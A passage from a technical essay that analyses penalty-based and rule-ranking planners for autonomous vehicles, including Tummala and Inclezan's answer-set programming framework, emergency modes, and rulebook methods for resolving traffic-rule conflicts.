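\mathit{add\_penalty}(R, P, I) \leftarrow\ &\mathit{rule}(R),\ \mathit{holds}(R, I),\ \mathit{head}(R, \mathit{neg}(\mathit{permitted}(E))),\\
&\mathit{occurs}(E, I),\ \mathit{penalty}(R, P)
\end{aligned}
$$

The arrow means "if", and the commas mean "and". The program records a penalty of $P$ points for rule $R$ at step $I$ if the rule applies at that step, its conclusion forbids action $E$, the car does $E$ at that step, and the rule's penalty is $P$. The other two cases differ only in the conclusion and in whether the action occurs.

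AOPL treats a prohibition ("you may not enter") and a duty to refrain ("you must not enter") as separate unless the author links them, even though the two mean the same thing in everyday speech. If an author wrote the same ban in both forms, each with its own penalty, a single violation would incur both penalties.

Duties to act need extra care, because a car omits nearly every action at nearly every moment. The condition of rule 6 doesn't include the car's location, so read literally, the rule would penalise a car at location 6 for failing to stop at location 5, where people are crossing. Tummala and Inclezan intend the rule to apply only at the car's own location. An improved version of their program enforces this by checking whether the car can physically carry out the action at that step, which rules out stopping at any other location. They added the check to make the program faster.

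### Adding up a plan's penalties

The total for a plan is the sum over all steps and all violated rules:

$$
\text{total penalty} = \sum_{i}\ \sum_{r\ \text{violated at step}\ i} p(r, i)
$$

where $p(r, i)$ is the penalty for violating rule $r$ at step $i$. An action that breaks two rules gets both penalties.

In the fast plan, the car drives from location 6 to location 10 by way of 8, 7 and 9, speeding all the way and entering a no-entry street.

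| Step | Action | Speed limit | Over the limit | Rules violated | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drive from 6 to 8 at 45 mph | 15 mph | 30 mph | 3 (no entry) and 1 (speeding) | 3 + 3 |
| 1 | Drive from 8 to 7 at 85 mph | 45 mph | 40 mph | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Drive from 7 to 9 at 45 mph | 15 mph | 30 mph | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Drive from 9 to 10 at 85 mph | 25 mph | 60 mph | 1 | 3 |

The five penalties add up to 15 points. (The paper lists four actions in one column and five penalties in another, so some penalties appear next to the wrong action. The last number in each penalty gives the correct step.) If the car drove the same route within the speed limits, it would get only the three points for the no-entry street.

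Driving on the last stretch is far more dangerous than on the first, but 60 mph over the limit carries the same three-point penalty as 30 mph over. Once the car is 20 mph over the limit, going faster adds no further penalty. A rule's author can avoid this by choosing different grades. In a program that schedules hospital nurses, Merhout and Inclezan set the penalty for an understaffed shift at five points plus one for every missing nurse, so a worse shortage always gets a larger penalty.

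The total also depends on how the map divides a journey into steps. If a mapmaker added a location halfway along the street from 9 to 10, the same driving would take two steps and incur six points. Measuring a violation by its length in metres or seconds, as Halder and colleagues do for trajectories, avoids this problem.

Counting by steps does have one use on the blocked road, because a penalty for obstructing traffic would grow with every step the car waits behind the van, until waiting carried a larger penalty than passing.

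### What the language adds to ordinary soft constraints

ASP already has soft constraints, and the program passes its penalties to the solver in that form. Tummala and Inclezan give three advantages of writing the rules in a separate language first: a record of which rules the car broke, a way to express that one rule overrides another, and automatic checks for badly written rules.

The record is useful, but it is the weakest of the three reasons, because an engineer who gives every rule its own slack variable can also see afterwards which rules the car broke. AOPL-P adds a label that the program can connect to a sentence in plain English. Merhout and Inclezan use such labels to explain the nurse scheduling program's decisions. When a user asks why a nurse named Zelda has a certain Saturday off, the program forbids that choice, computes a new schedule and reports the penalty that appears.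 In this case, the penalty is for violating Zelda's preference that her days off start on a Saturday. A passenger could likewise ask why the car crossed the line and learn which rules the alternatives would have broken.

Nine of the twelve survey participants said that this explanation made sense on first reading. Five of the twelve wanted more information for a second explanation, about a nurse called Howard. That explanation also went further than the evidence. When the solver went five seconds without finding a new schedule, the program used the latest one. It then reported that every possible schedule with Howard on the day shift would break a rule, which an unfinished search can't establish.

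The checks are a stronger reason for using the language, and Glaze and Inclezan give this reason themselves. *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) describes a program that looks for actions the rules both permit and forbid, situations no rule covers, and duties to do something forbidden. In one example, taken from Gelfond and Lobo, a military officer may not command a mission they authorised, but a colonel may. If both rules are strict, they contradict each other when a colonel authorised the mission. Gelfond and Lobo assumed that the policy's author meant the colonel's rule as an exception. Inclezan objects to leaving such guesses to a programmer, who may know less about the subject than the author. The program instead shows the author the two conflicting sentences and the facts that make them conflict.

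Contradictions are harder to notice in a planner with penalties than in one with hard constraints. Suppose one strict rule requires the car to drive on when a police officer waves it through, and another forbids it to cross on red. If an officer waves the car through a red light, a planner with hard constraints finds no plan, and the engineers learn that something is wrong. A planner with penalties breaks whichever rule has the smaller penalty, and the mistake in the rules can go unnoticed for years. A check of the kind Inclezan describes would find it before the car went on the road. Whoever wrote the rules could then make both defeasible and let the officer's signal override the light.

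### Clear rules and expert penalties

Tummala and Inclezan assume that the rules are unambiguous, meaning that they lead to exactly one set of permissions and duties in every situation. They expect this of any well-designed set of rules and leave ambiguous rule sets to later research.

If this assumption fails, violations can go unpenalized. Suppose the Traffic Norms lacked rule 10, which makes the speeding rule override the permission to drive on green. Two defeasible rules would then conflict when a car speeds through a green light, and neither would override the other. ASP would produce two solutions, one in which the car may drive at that speed and one in which it may not. A solver that minimizes the total penalty would pick the first, which has no penalty for speeding.

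They also assume that someone else will supply the penalties, and write that in practice experts in ethics and traffic regulation would determine them. The language can store any number the experts choose, but it provides no way to decide whether ignoring a no-entry sign should carry a higher penalty than ignoring a stop sign.

The experts would also have to cover every case. Tummala noted in 2023 that nobody can write a penalty for every possible action, and asked whether actions without one should get a default value. AOPL-P, as published in 2025, has no such default. If an author writes a rule but forgets its penalty line, the car can break that rule without penalty. An action that no rule mentions also carries no penalty, however dangerous it is.

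## How the penalty planner chooses, and what its tests showed

A planner has to weigh each plan's total penalty against the time the plan takes. In the framework by Tummala and Inclezan, how it weighs them depends on the behaviour mode, which a human controller picks. Behaviour modes come from *Plan Selection Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* by Harders and Inclezan (2023), whose planner had three modes and no penalties.

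### Why the shortest plan was not enough

Harders and Inclezan's Safe mode prioritizes actions that the rules explicitly permit, even if they make the plan longer. Normal mode chooses the shortest plan and uses explicit permission only to break ties. Both modes discard every plan that contains a violation. Risky mode ignores the rules and chooses the shortest plan. It doesn't favor violations for their own sake, but it allows any that shorten the plan.

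The shortest plan here is the one with the fewest actions. Tummala and Inclezan show what this leaves out with a car that has to get from location 6 to location 1 in their simulated town. It has at least three plans, each with four drives:

- go through 5, 4 and 3 without stopping for people who are crossing the street, and possibly run a red light at the end;
- enter the no-entry street, go through 8, 7 and 2, and drive the last stretch at 65 mph where the limit is 45;
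- take the same no-entry route but drive the last stretch at 45 mph.

Risky mode rates all three equally. With penalties, driving the last stretch at 65 mph adds three points, which favors keeping to 45.

Measuring violations as a share of the plan doesn't solve the problem. Inclezan and colleagues defined a "lazy" mode that keeps every duty and then minimises the percentage of actions that break a prohibition. One forbidden action is 25 per cent of a four-action plan but only 10 per cent of a ten-action plan, so an agent could improve its score by adding harmless actions.

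Something similar happened in their tests with a "cautious" mode, which maximises the percentage of explicitly permitted actions. In one building, the agent could have reached its goal in four actions but chose a plan with ten, just so it could unlock a door, which the rules explicitly permitted. Adding up penalties avoids this because harmless actions never lower the total.

The number of actions is also a poor measure of time. The older planner sometimes had a law-abiding car drive at 5 mph on a 25 mph street, because a drive counts as one action at any speed. Inclezan and colleagues warn that such driving would cause traffic jams and could provoke unsafe behaviour from other drivers.

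### Emergency and non-emergency modes

Tummala and Inclezan therefore measure time. Driving between two neighbouring locations takes 15 units at up to 35 mph, 10 units at 36 to 55 mph, and 5 units above 55 mph. Stopping takes 2 units. Let $T(p)$ be the total time of plan $p$ and $P(p)$ its total penalty. The new planner has two main modes:

- In emergency mode, it minimises $T$ and uses $P$ only to choose between equally fast plans.
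- In non-emergency mode, it minimises $P$ and uses $T$ only to choose between plans with equal penalties.

Answer set programming can express both orders directly. As *Learning Automata-Based Complex Event Patterns in Answer Set Programming* (2022) explains, each soft constraint has a weight and a priority level, and the solver minimises the total at the highest level before it turns to the next. The planner needs two such constraints:

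$$
\begin{aligned}
&:\sim\ \mathit{add\_penalty}(R, P, I),\ \mathit{penalty\_priority}(Y).\quad [P@Y,\ R,\ I]\\
&:\sim\ \mathit{add\_time}(T, I),\ \mathit{time\_priority}(Y).\quad [T@Y,\ I]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line adds $P$ points at level $Y$ for each rule $R$ that the car breaks at step $I$. The second adds $T$ time units at its own level for the action at step $I$. The emergency setting puts time at level 2 and penalties at level 1, and the non-emergency setting swaps them. If the rules are consistent and unambiguous, the solver is guaranteed to find the best plan under the chosen order.

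The fast and the lawful plan for the trip from location 6 to location 10 come from these two modes.

| Mode | Plan | Time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 6 to 8 at 45 mph, to 7 at 85, to 9 at 45, to 10 at 85 | 10 + 5 + 10 + 5 = 30 | 15 |
| Non-emergency | 6 to 11 at 15 mph, to 12 at 65, to 14 at 15, stop for a school bus, to 13 at 25, to 10 at 15 | 15 + 5 + 15 + 2 + 15 + 15 = 67 | 0 |

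The emergency plan saves 37 units of time and adds 15 penalty points. Emergency mode does not weigh time against penalties, so the planner would choose a plan with even 150 more points to save a single unit. For example, running a red light adds 3 points and waiting takes at least 2 units, but an emergency car runs the light whenever this makes the trip shorter.

Non-emergency mode is just as one-sided in the other direction, and would drive for three extra hours to avoid a one-point penalty. Unlike the older Normal mode, it still returns a plan when every plan breaks a rule. A non-emergency car takes a lawful detour around the broken-down van if there is one, however long it is. If the van's road is the only way to the destination, the car passes the van in whichever way has the lower penalty.

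### Putting a price on penalty points

An engineer who wants a real trade-off can put time and penalties into one sum:

$$C(p) = T(p) + k\,P(p)$$

Here $k$ is the number of time units that one penalty point is worth. The plans in the table have equal costs when

$$30 + 15k = 67, \qquad k = \tfrac{37}{15} \approx 2.5$$

If these were the only two plans, the car would speed down the no-entry street for any $k$ below about 2.5 and go the long way round for any $k$ above it.

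On the short route, the car can also enter the no-entry street but keep to every speed limit, or speed on only some stretches. The table below shows these plans, calculated from Tummala and Inclezan's time units and penalties. It leaves out speeding on the long route.

| Plan | Time | Penalty | Has the lowest cost when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route, no violation | 67 | 0 | $k$ is above 4 |
| No-entry street, no speeding | 55 | 3 | $k$ is between 3.33 and 4 |
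| No-entry street, speeding on the last stretch only | 45 | 6 | $k$ is between 1.67 and 3.33 |
| The same, and speeding on one more stretch | 40 | 9 | never, except in a tie at 1.67 |
| The same, and speeding on two more stretches | 35 | 12 | never, except in a tie at 1.67 |
| No-entry street, speeding on all four stretches | 30 | 15 | $k$ is below 1.67 |

At a penalty weight of 2.5, the two original plans tie at a total of about 67. The car would choose neither, because the plan that speeds only on the last stretch totals about 60. Minimizing a sum can therefore produce compromises that neither of the two modes would choose.

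The modes are the two ends of the same scale. A very small $k$ leads to the emergency plan and a very large one to the non-emergency plan. *Computing Preferred Answer Sets by Meta-Interpretation in Answer Set Programming* gives the general result that a single weighted sum can reproduce any set of priority levels if the multipliers are large enough that one higher-level violation outweighs all lower-level violations combined.

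Tummala and Inclezan describe their framework as utilitarian, meaning that it judges actions by their results. That description fits the sum better than their modes. A utilitarian would weigh how much time a violation saves, but in non-emergency mode that time counts only when the penalties are equal.

The drawback of a sum is that somebody has to choose $k$ and justify the choice. A value of 2.5 means little outside the simulated town, because the town's time units have no fixed length in seconds. Using the same $k$ for every trip would also treat a late commuter like a passenger who is bleeding. An engineer could set a lower $k$ for medical trips, but then $k$ becomes another kind of emergency switch.

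In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) describe a system that corrects an agent that has learned to collect rewards but not to follow certain rules. They define two ways to choose a plan. Under strict priorities, the agent minimises violations and then stays as close as it can to what it learned. Under a weighted sum, it maximises expected reward minus penalties. Adam and Eiter used the sum in their experiments so that the agent wouldn't get stuck when no plan kept every rule, but they made violations weigh more than rewards. A sum with heavy penalties behaves much like strict priorities, so the choice between the two matters less when penalties are heavy.

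### Violations that could hurt people

On the three-point scale, an emergency car would drive through a group of pedestrians to save time. To prevent this, Tummala and Inclezan mark the 50 points they propose for the rules on pedestrians and school buses as a high penalty. They then add a hard constraint:

$$\leftarrow\ \mathit{add\_penalty}(R, H, I),\ \mathit{high\_penalty}(H)$$

An arrow with nothing in front of it makes the solver discard every plan that meets the condition, in this case every plan with a high penalty at any step. The size of the penalty therefore makes no difference, and 4 would protect pedestrians as well as 50, provided that no ordinary violation had the same penalty.

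This safeguard brings back a rule that the car can never break, so the planner again has no plan if the vehicle that has broken down on the only road is a school bus.

Tummala and Inclezan offer a softer version for cases in which some harm is unavoidable. They mention the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill people on one track or another. The controller removes the hard constraint and tells the solver to minimise high penalties at priority level 3, above time and ordinary penalties. If every plan involves failing to stop for pedestrians somewhere, the car takes the plan in which this happens least often. The penalty is for breaking the rule, so the number of people at each crossing doesn't affect the choice.

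Both versions protect people only where a rule mentions them. The penalties for running a red light, rolling through a stop sign and speeding stay the same. These rules exist largely to prevent injuries, but an emergency car may break all of them at once to arrive a little sooner. A car that runs a red light at high speed can kill somebody without breaking the rule about pedestrians, for example by hitting another car.

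Choosing which rules to flag therefore does more to protect people than any of the penalties from one to three. An engineer could also flag red lights, but each additional flag makes it more likely that the planner finds no plan.

### Planning to a deadline

Tummala and Inclezan also describe a mode for somebody who has to arrive by a certain time and wants to break as few rules as possible on the way. The planner discards every plan that takes longer than a limit $M$ and minimises the penalty among the rest:

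$$\text{minimise } P(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad T(p) \le M$$

With the plans worked out above, the deadline determines how far the car departs from the rules:

| Deadline | Lowest penalty | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 67 or later | 0 | Takes the long route |
| 55 to 66 | 3 | Enters the no-entry street and keeps to the limits |
| 45 to 54 | 6 | Also speeds on the last stretch |
| 40 to 44 | 9 | Also speeds on one more stretch |
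| 30 | 15 | Speeds all the way |

Setting a deadline fits the idea of limited noncompliance better than the other modes do. If a passenger has to reach hospital within 60 units, the car drives down one no-entry street but stays within the speed limit. In emergency mode, it would drive the same passenger at 85 mph to arrive 30 units early. With a deadline, people can also check afterwards whether the trip really had to take no more than 60 units.

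The mode has weaknesses too. Medical deadlines are rarely exact, but with a deadline of 60 units, the planner accepts a plan that takes 60 and rejects one that takes 61. If no plan meets the deadline, it returns nothing, although arriving slightly late may be far better than not leaving. A tight deadline can still justify many violations, so a controller who enters 30 when 55 would do gets the full emergency plan.

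As published, the mode doesn't minimise time once a plan meets the deadline, so the solver may return the slower of two plans with equal penalties. An engineer can easily fix this by adding time as a lower-priority objective.

A limit on the total penalty would keep tight deadlines from producing reckless plans. In his 2023 sketch, Tummala raised the possibility of a maximum penalty that would automatically disable any agent that exceeded it. A planner could apply such a limit before the car sets off. Under a limit of six points, the fastest plan from 6 to 10 takes 45 units, so a deadline of 30 would produce no plan. Tummala and Inclezan's experiments cover only the emergency and non-emergency modes, so nobody has yet measured how the deadline mode performs.

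### Tests in a building and a simulated town

Tummala and Inclezan compared their planner with the one by Harders and Inclezan on the same laptop, running each scenario ten times and averaging the results.

The building has nine rooms, and an agent has to get from one to another. Some doors are locked, some open only from one side, and some rooms are on fire or contaminated. The rules include using a key before a badge and staying out of burning rooms. In all 14 scenarios, the new planner's non-emergency plans had as many actions as the old planner's Normal plans, and its emergency plans had as many as the old planner's Risky plans. In one scenario, the emergency plan had three actions and the non-emergency plan had ten. The new planner was about ten times faster, probably because it doesn't have to calculate percentages.

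The new planner was slower in the town, where planning also includes choosing a speed for every street. The table gives the range of average run times across the scenarios, with both modes combined.

| Test | New planner | New planner, improved version | Older planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 14 scenarios | 0.15 to 0.42 s | not reported | 2.3 to 3.4 s |
| Town, 10 scenarios with six possible speeds | 3.6 to 5.5 s | 2.6 to 3.4 s | 0.6 to 1.8 s |
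| Town, 3 scenarios with eleven possible speeds | 12.6 to 18.6 s | 4.5 to 6.0 s | 0.6 to 1.2 s |

The new planner's solver went through 3 to 16 rounds of optimisation, compared with 2 to 6 for the older planner's. The older planner stops optimising sooner because it doesn't take the car's speed into account, while the new one keeps improving its speeds. The improved version ignores rules about actions the car can't physically carry out at that moment.

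Adding possible speeds slows the solver because the combinations multiply. Six drives allow 46,656 combinations with six possible speeds each, and almost 1.8 million with eleven. The solver doesn't have to try every one, but its work still grows quickly. The three slowest scenarios also contained more obstacles, so their times don't isolate the effect of the speeds. In a separate test that does isolate it, Tummala and Inclezan gave the original version eight speeds instead of six in the ten easier scenarios, and the slowest average rose from 5.5 to 13.6 seconds.

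Scenario 5 shows the difference in behaviour most clearly. The car has to get from location 6 to location 4 in an emergency, and pedestrians are crossing at location 5 when it arrives there. The older planner in Risky mode drives to 5 at 65 mph and continues to 4 at 15 mph without stopping. The new planner drives to 5 at 85 mph, stops for the pedestrians, and continues to 4 at 45 mph.

The plan that stops has three actions instead of two, but it takes 17 of Tummala and Inclezan's time units rather than 20, because the older plan spends unnecessary time on the second street. In six of the thirteen town scenarios, the older planner's Risky plan had fewer actions than the new emergency plan. Tummala and Inclezan attribute this to the new planner's car stopping for pedestrians and school buses.

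Tummala and Inclezan conclude that the new planner produces better plans. This is clearly right for the pedestrians. It is less impressive as a general finding, because the new planner minimises time and penalties, and the older one was never designed to minimise either. A stronger test would compare the new planner with one that has the same information but uses another method, such as ranked rules. They report the number of actions in every plan, but give total times and penalties only for the trip from 6 to 10. Readers therefore can't see how many points the emergency plans usually incurred, or how much time they saved.

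### From the simulated town to a road

The town has 14 locations and one moving car. No other driver reacts when the car speeds or enters a street the wrong way, so the simulation can't show the main danger of either. The planner also has information about future events. When it plans the trip from location 6 to location 10, this includes a school bus that will be standing between locations 14 and 13 at step 3. A real car has no information about the bus until its cameras detect it.

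A run time of a few seconds is acceptable for choosing a route before the car sets off or while it is stopped behind a broken-down van. It is far too long to react to a lorry pulling out, since a car at 30 mph covers about 40 metres in three seconds.

Adam and Eiter show that the same kind of solver can be much faster if it plans only a few steps ahead and considers only the area around the agent. They tested this on the video game Pacman with a rule against eating ghosts. On the largest board, the learned player ate about 2.3 ghosts per game. When the solver looked six steps ahead, the player ate 0.03 ghosts per game and won 88 per cent of games instead of 81, but its average score was lower. The average time to compute a plan stayed within 54 milliseconds.

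The solver also handled an uncertain future by checking every way the other creatures might move, which can be slow. In a grid game where the agent has to avoid trampling plants and frogs, the solver took about 0.4 seconds per decision with only plants, which stay put. With moving frogs and the same settings, it took 6.5 seconds. Looking less far ahead cut this to about half a second and still prevented most of the deaths.

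A car that plans only six steps ahead can't account for the extra half hour a lawful detour will take, so it would need a second planner for the whole trip. Neither group has tried its planner on a real vehicle.

The penalties are also untested. Tummala and Inclezan's scale is illustrative, and they plan to work with ethics experts on a better one. The experiments show that the planner minimises the penalties it is given, but the emergency plans suggest that those penalties don't lead to good driving.

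### Why the emergency car drives at 85 mph

The emergency car reaches 85 mph on its way to location 10 and also in Scenario 5, as it approaches a crossing with people on it. The simulated car then stops instantly. A real car braking hard from 85 mph needs roughly 100 metres to stop, so a plan that counts as safe in the simulation could kill the pedestrians.

The car gains nothing from going so fast, even in the simulation. At 65 mph, it would arrive at the same moment with the same penalty, because both speeds fall in the fastest time band and carry the top penalty for speeding. The solver has no reason to prefer either speed, so the choice of 85 is arbitrary. (On the streets with a 15 mph limit, the car stays at 45 mph, although the time units would reward going faster. The simulation probably caps the speed there.)

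A penalty scale whose points kept rising with speed would help a little. The emergency car would choose 65 mph over 85, because the planner's time bands treat the two as equally fast and penalties then decide between them. But those bands are unrealistic, and correcting them would undo the improvement. With real travel times, 85 mph is always quicker than 65, and in emergency mode any saving in time outweighs any ordinary penalty, so the car would go back to 85 mph.

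The remedy has to limit which violations the planner will accept to save time. An engineer could use a sum in which the penalty for speeding rises steeply, or apply the safeguard for pedestrians to extreme speeds. If the rules flagged driving 20 mph or more over the limit as a high penalty, no plan could include it. Given the speeds in the published plans, the car could then not save time by speeding on the short route. Its fastest plan there would be to enter the no-entry street and keep to the speed limits, for 55 time units and three points. That is 25 units slower than the published emergency plan but 12 units faster than the lawful route.

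## The case for ranking rules instead of adding up penalties

When a planner adds up penalties, enough small violations can outweigh a large one. On the scale that Tummala and Inclezan use for their simulated town, driving 8 mph over a low speed limit adds one point and running a red light adds three. Suppose a car has two equally fast plans. One speeds by 8 mph on three such streets, and the other keeps to every limit but runs a red light. Both total three points, so the planner rates them as equally bad. If the first plan involved speeding on a fourth street, the planner would choose to run the red light.

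Many engineers think that no amount of slight speeding should justify running a red light, so they rank the rules by importance instead of adding up penalties. The planner compares two plans on the most important rule first and turns to the next rule only if the plans tie. With the red-light rule ranked above the speed limit, the car would speed on three streets, or thirty, rather than run a red light. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second if the first letters match.

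If a rule ranks above avoiding delay, an operator can't make the car break it by raising the penalty for delay. Unbreakable rules share this advantage, but they can leave the car without a plan when every plan breaks a rule. A ranking avoids this because it keeps every plan in the comparison, however many rules the plan breaks.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the version of this idea that they used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. A rulebook has three parts:

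- a set of rules;
- a violation measure for each rule, which is zero if an outcome complies and grows with the seriousness of the violation;
- a priority order, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked.

An outcome here includes the movements of everybody in the scene as well as the car's own trajectory. Let $r(x)$ be the violation of rule $r$ in outcome $x$. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, $x$ does better on some more important rule:

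$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

If the order ranks every pair of rules, this is the dictionary comparison.

The violation measure affects how a car behaves when it has to break a rule. If an engineer scored a 45 km/h speed limit as 0 for compliance and 1 for any excess, the rule would not discourage a car with a good reason to exceed the limit from going faster than 50. Censi and colleagues recommend measuring how long the car is over the limit, or multiplying that time by the greatest excess. For a collision with a person, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision still brakes as hard as it can. They use "no concept of infeasibility", because a car has to do something even when every option is terrible.

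Their example of an obstacle in the lane resembles the broken-down van. The car has four possible trajectories, and a 1 in the table marks a violation.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves its lane | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c: swing out of the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d: swing out further | 0 | 1 | 0 |

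The rule against getting blocked ranks highest and a preference for short paths ranks lowest. The rules on lane keeping and clearance fall in between, and neither outranks the other. Stopping is therefore the worst option, and c beats d because it is shorter. Options b and c are incomparable because each does better on a rule that the other breaks. b wins if an engineer ranks lane keeping above clearance, and c wins if the ranking is reversed. When Censi and colleagues ran their planner for a Renault Zoe with each ranking, the planned path changed in this way.

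Two rules can also have equal rank, and an engineer may then merge them into one by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) therefore describes weighted sums, in which all rules have equal rank, and full rankings, in which no two rules do, as special cases of a rulebook. Most practical systems fall between these two cases.

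### From a golf cart to real-time planners

In 1967, an engineer named Waltz proposed ranking objectives to avoid choosing weights, as Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) note in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*.

In 2013, several papers applied it to cars that can't reach their destination without breaking a rule, and this became known as minimum-violation planning. One of them, *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* by Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), included a trial on a vehicle. Of the trajectories that reach the destination, their planner picks the one that breaks the rules least, using travel time to break ties. A car behind the van would never wait forever, because a plan that ends there doesn't reach the destination.

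Reyes Castro and colleagues sorted their rules into three priority classes. The highest class required the car to stay off the pavement, and the second prohibited crossing a solid centre line. The lowest contained two rules, against driving in the wrong direction and against crossing a dotted line. Within that class they added up weighted violations, with a weight of 1 for each unit of time in the wrong direction and 10 for each crossing of a dotted line. In a simulation with two obstacles close together, the car returned to its own lane between them when the dotted-line rule was left out. With the rule included, staying in the oncoming lane had a lower total than returning (84.1 against 87.4), so the car stayed in that lane until it had passed both obstacles.

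The planner builds up its options by random sampling, so its answer improves with time. In one simulation, an early solution crossed a solid line twice, and a later one crossed it only once.

In the trial, the planner drove a golf cart fitted with laser scanners on the campus of the National University of Singapore. At about 10 km/h, the cart moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car and returned to its lane. This is the van example on a real road at low speed, but the trial left out the solid-line rule, so the planner didn't have to handle the violation that makes the van example hard.

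Emilio Frazzoli, who worked on the 2013 planner, also co-wrote the rulebook paper and *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021). The 2021 planner first treats every rule as a hard constraint. If it finds no trajectory, it relaxes the least important class of rules and tries again, then the next class alone, then both together, and so on up the ranking. $N$ classes have $2^N$ combinations, so ten classes could require up to 1,024 attempts.

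Veer and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, avoided this search by converting the ranking into a single reward. A trajectory earns a fixed amount for each rule it keeps, and each rule is worth more than all the less important ones combined. With three rules and their factor of 2.01 between successive ranks, the amounts are about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0, so a trajectory that keeps only the top rule beats one that keeps only the other two. Their planner needed about a tenth of a second per plan on a desktop computer with a graphics card, and they used the same settings in all six simulated scenes.

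Their reward depends mainly on whether the car kept each rule. The severity of a violation affects only a small tie-breaking term, which is averaged over all the rules. Crossing a line by a centimetre therefore reduces the main reward as much as crossing it by a metre.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) builds the rule priorities into the slack variables of soft constraints.

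### Measuring violations in space and time

The planner by Halder and colleagues is the most developed of these. It ranks every rule and measures the extent of each violation, but still gives each trajectory a single number.

The problems with adding up penalties begin with how each violation is measured. Suppose two trajectories pass a van, and both go a metre over the centre line. One returns to its lane afterwards and the other stays in the oncoming lane. A planner that records only the greatest distance over the line records the same violation for both. If it records only the duration, being slightly over the line counts the same as being far over it for the same time.

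Halder and colleagues combine the two. In simplified form, the violation of the lane rule at moment $k$ is

$$v(k) = \max_{\tau}\left( d(k+\tau) + w\,\frac{\tau}{K} \right)$$

where $d(k+\tau)$ is the distance over the line $\tau$ steps later, $K$ is the number of steps in the plan, and the maximum covers the time until the car is back in its lane. A small $w$ makes the planner keep the distance small, and a large one makes it keep the violation short.

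In a simulation, the car had to make room for an ambulance at a junction. With a measure of duration alone, the car drove off the road and didn't come back. With the combined measure, it moved aside and soon returned to its lane.

### Packing a ranking into one number

The planner then sorts each violation into one of a limited number of levels, where 0 means full compliance. Driving 0.5 km/h over the speed limit might share a level with driving 1 km/h over, while driving 10 km/h over belongs in a much higher one.

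For the blocked lane, Halder and colleagues rank avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The collision rule has one violation level, the progress rule has six and the lane rule has three. They describe each trajectory by listing its violation level for each rule in order of importance, such as [0, 1, 1].

The planner turns the list into one number by writing each rule's level in binary, with one digit for collision, three for progress and two for lane keeping. It then joins these blocks of digits into a single binary number, with the most important rule on the left.

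| Trajectory | Levels | Binary digits | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the vehicle and returns to its lane | [0, 1, 1] | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Passes but doesn't return | [0, 1, 2] | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but doesn't return | [0, 1, 3] | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane and makes little progress | [0, 5, 0] | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Collides | [1, 4, 0] | 1 100 00 | 48 |

The planner picks the trajectory with the lowest number, so the car passes and returns to its lane. In ordinary arithmetic, the planner is adding up penalties of 1 for each level of lane violation, 4 for each level of lost progress and 32 for a collision. The colliding trajectory gets 32 + 4 × 4 = 48.

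In general, let $c_i$ be the level for rule $i$, with rule 1 the most important, and let $B_i$ be the number of binary digits that all the less important rules need together. The total is

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, 2^{B_i}$$

Halder and colleagues prove that this total always puts trajectories in the same order as the ranking. If two trajectories tie on every rule above rule $i$ and differ on rule $i$, the one that does worse on rule $i$ is at least one level higher there, which adds at least $2^{B_i}$ to its total. The less important rules together have $B_i$ digits, so they can add at most $2^{B_i} - 1$, which is too little to make up the difference. In the blocked lane, the worst possible progress and lane levels together add 6 × 4 + 3 = 27, which is less than the 32 for a collision.

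The proof narrows the disagreement between supporters of rankings and supporters of penalties, because it shows that well-chosen penalties reproduce a ranking exactly as long as each rule has finitely many violation levels. In the opening example, adding up penalties favored running the red light over speeding on four streets because the red-light penalty was too small for the number of speeding violations a plan can contain. If a plan could contain at most 20 speeding violations, at up to three points each, a red-light penalty of 61 would make the sum agree with the ranking.

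These penalties grow quickly. Halder and colleagues' driving tests use twelve rules, ten of which have 31 violation levels. The total penalty needs 52 binary digits, and a collision adds about a million billion times as much as the lowest level of the least important rule. A computer can easily handle such numbers, but an official judging how bad each violation is would not arrive at them.

### Why tiny differences cause trouble

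The equivalence depends on the levels, but most violations are continuous quantities, such as metres or seconds, and can differ by any amount, however small. Halder and colleagues give the example of two trajectories with costs of [3.005, 100] and [3.006, 2]. Under a strict ranking, the first trajectory ranks higher because it is 0.001 better on the more important rule, although it is fifty times worse on the other.

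A weighted sum agrees with the ranking here only if the weight on the more important rule is above 98,000, since 0.001 times the weight has to exceed the difference of 98 in the other penalty. If the 0.001 difference were a thousand times smaller, the weight would have to be a thousand times larger, so no fixed weight is large enough for every case.

No other formula for combining the costs into a single score can reproduce the ranking either. Suppose a function $u$ gave every pair of costs $(x, y)$ a score that preserved the ranking. For each value of $x$, the score $u(x, 0)$ would be lower than $u(x, 1)$, with a gap between them. The gaps for different values of $x$ couldn't overlap, because any pair with a smaller $x$ must score lower than any pair with a larger one. Each gap would contain a fraction, so there would be at least as many fractions as values of $x$. But $x$ can take a continuous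 range of real values, and there are more real numbers in such a range than fractions, so no such function exists.

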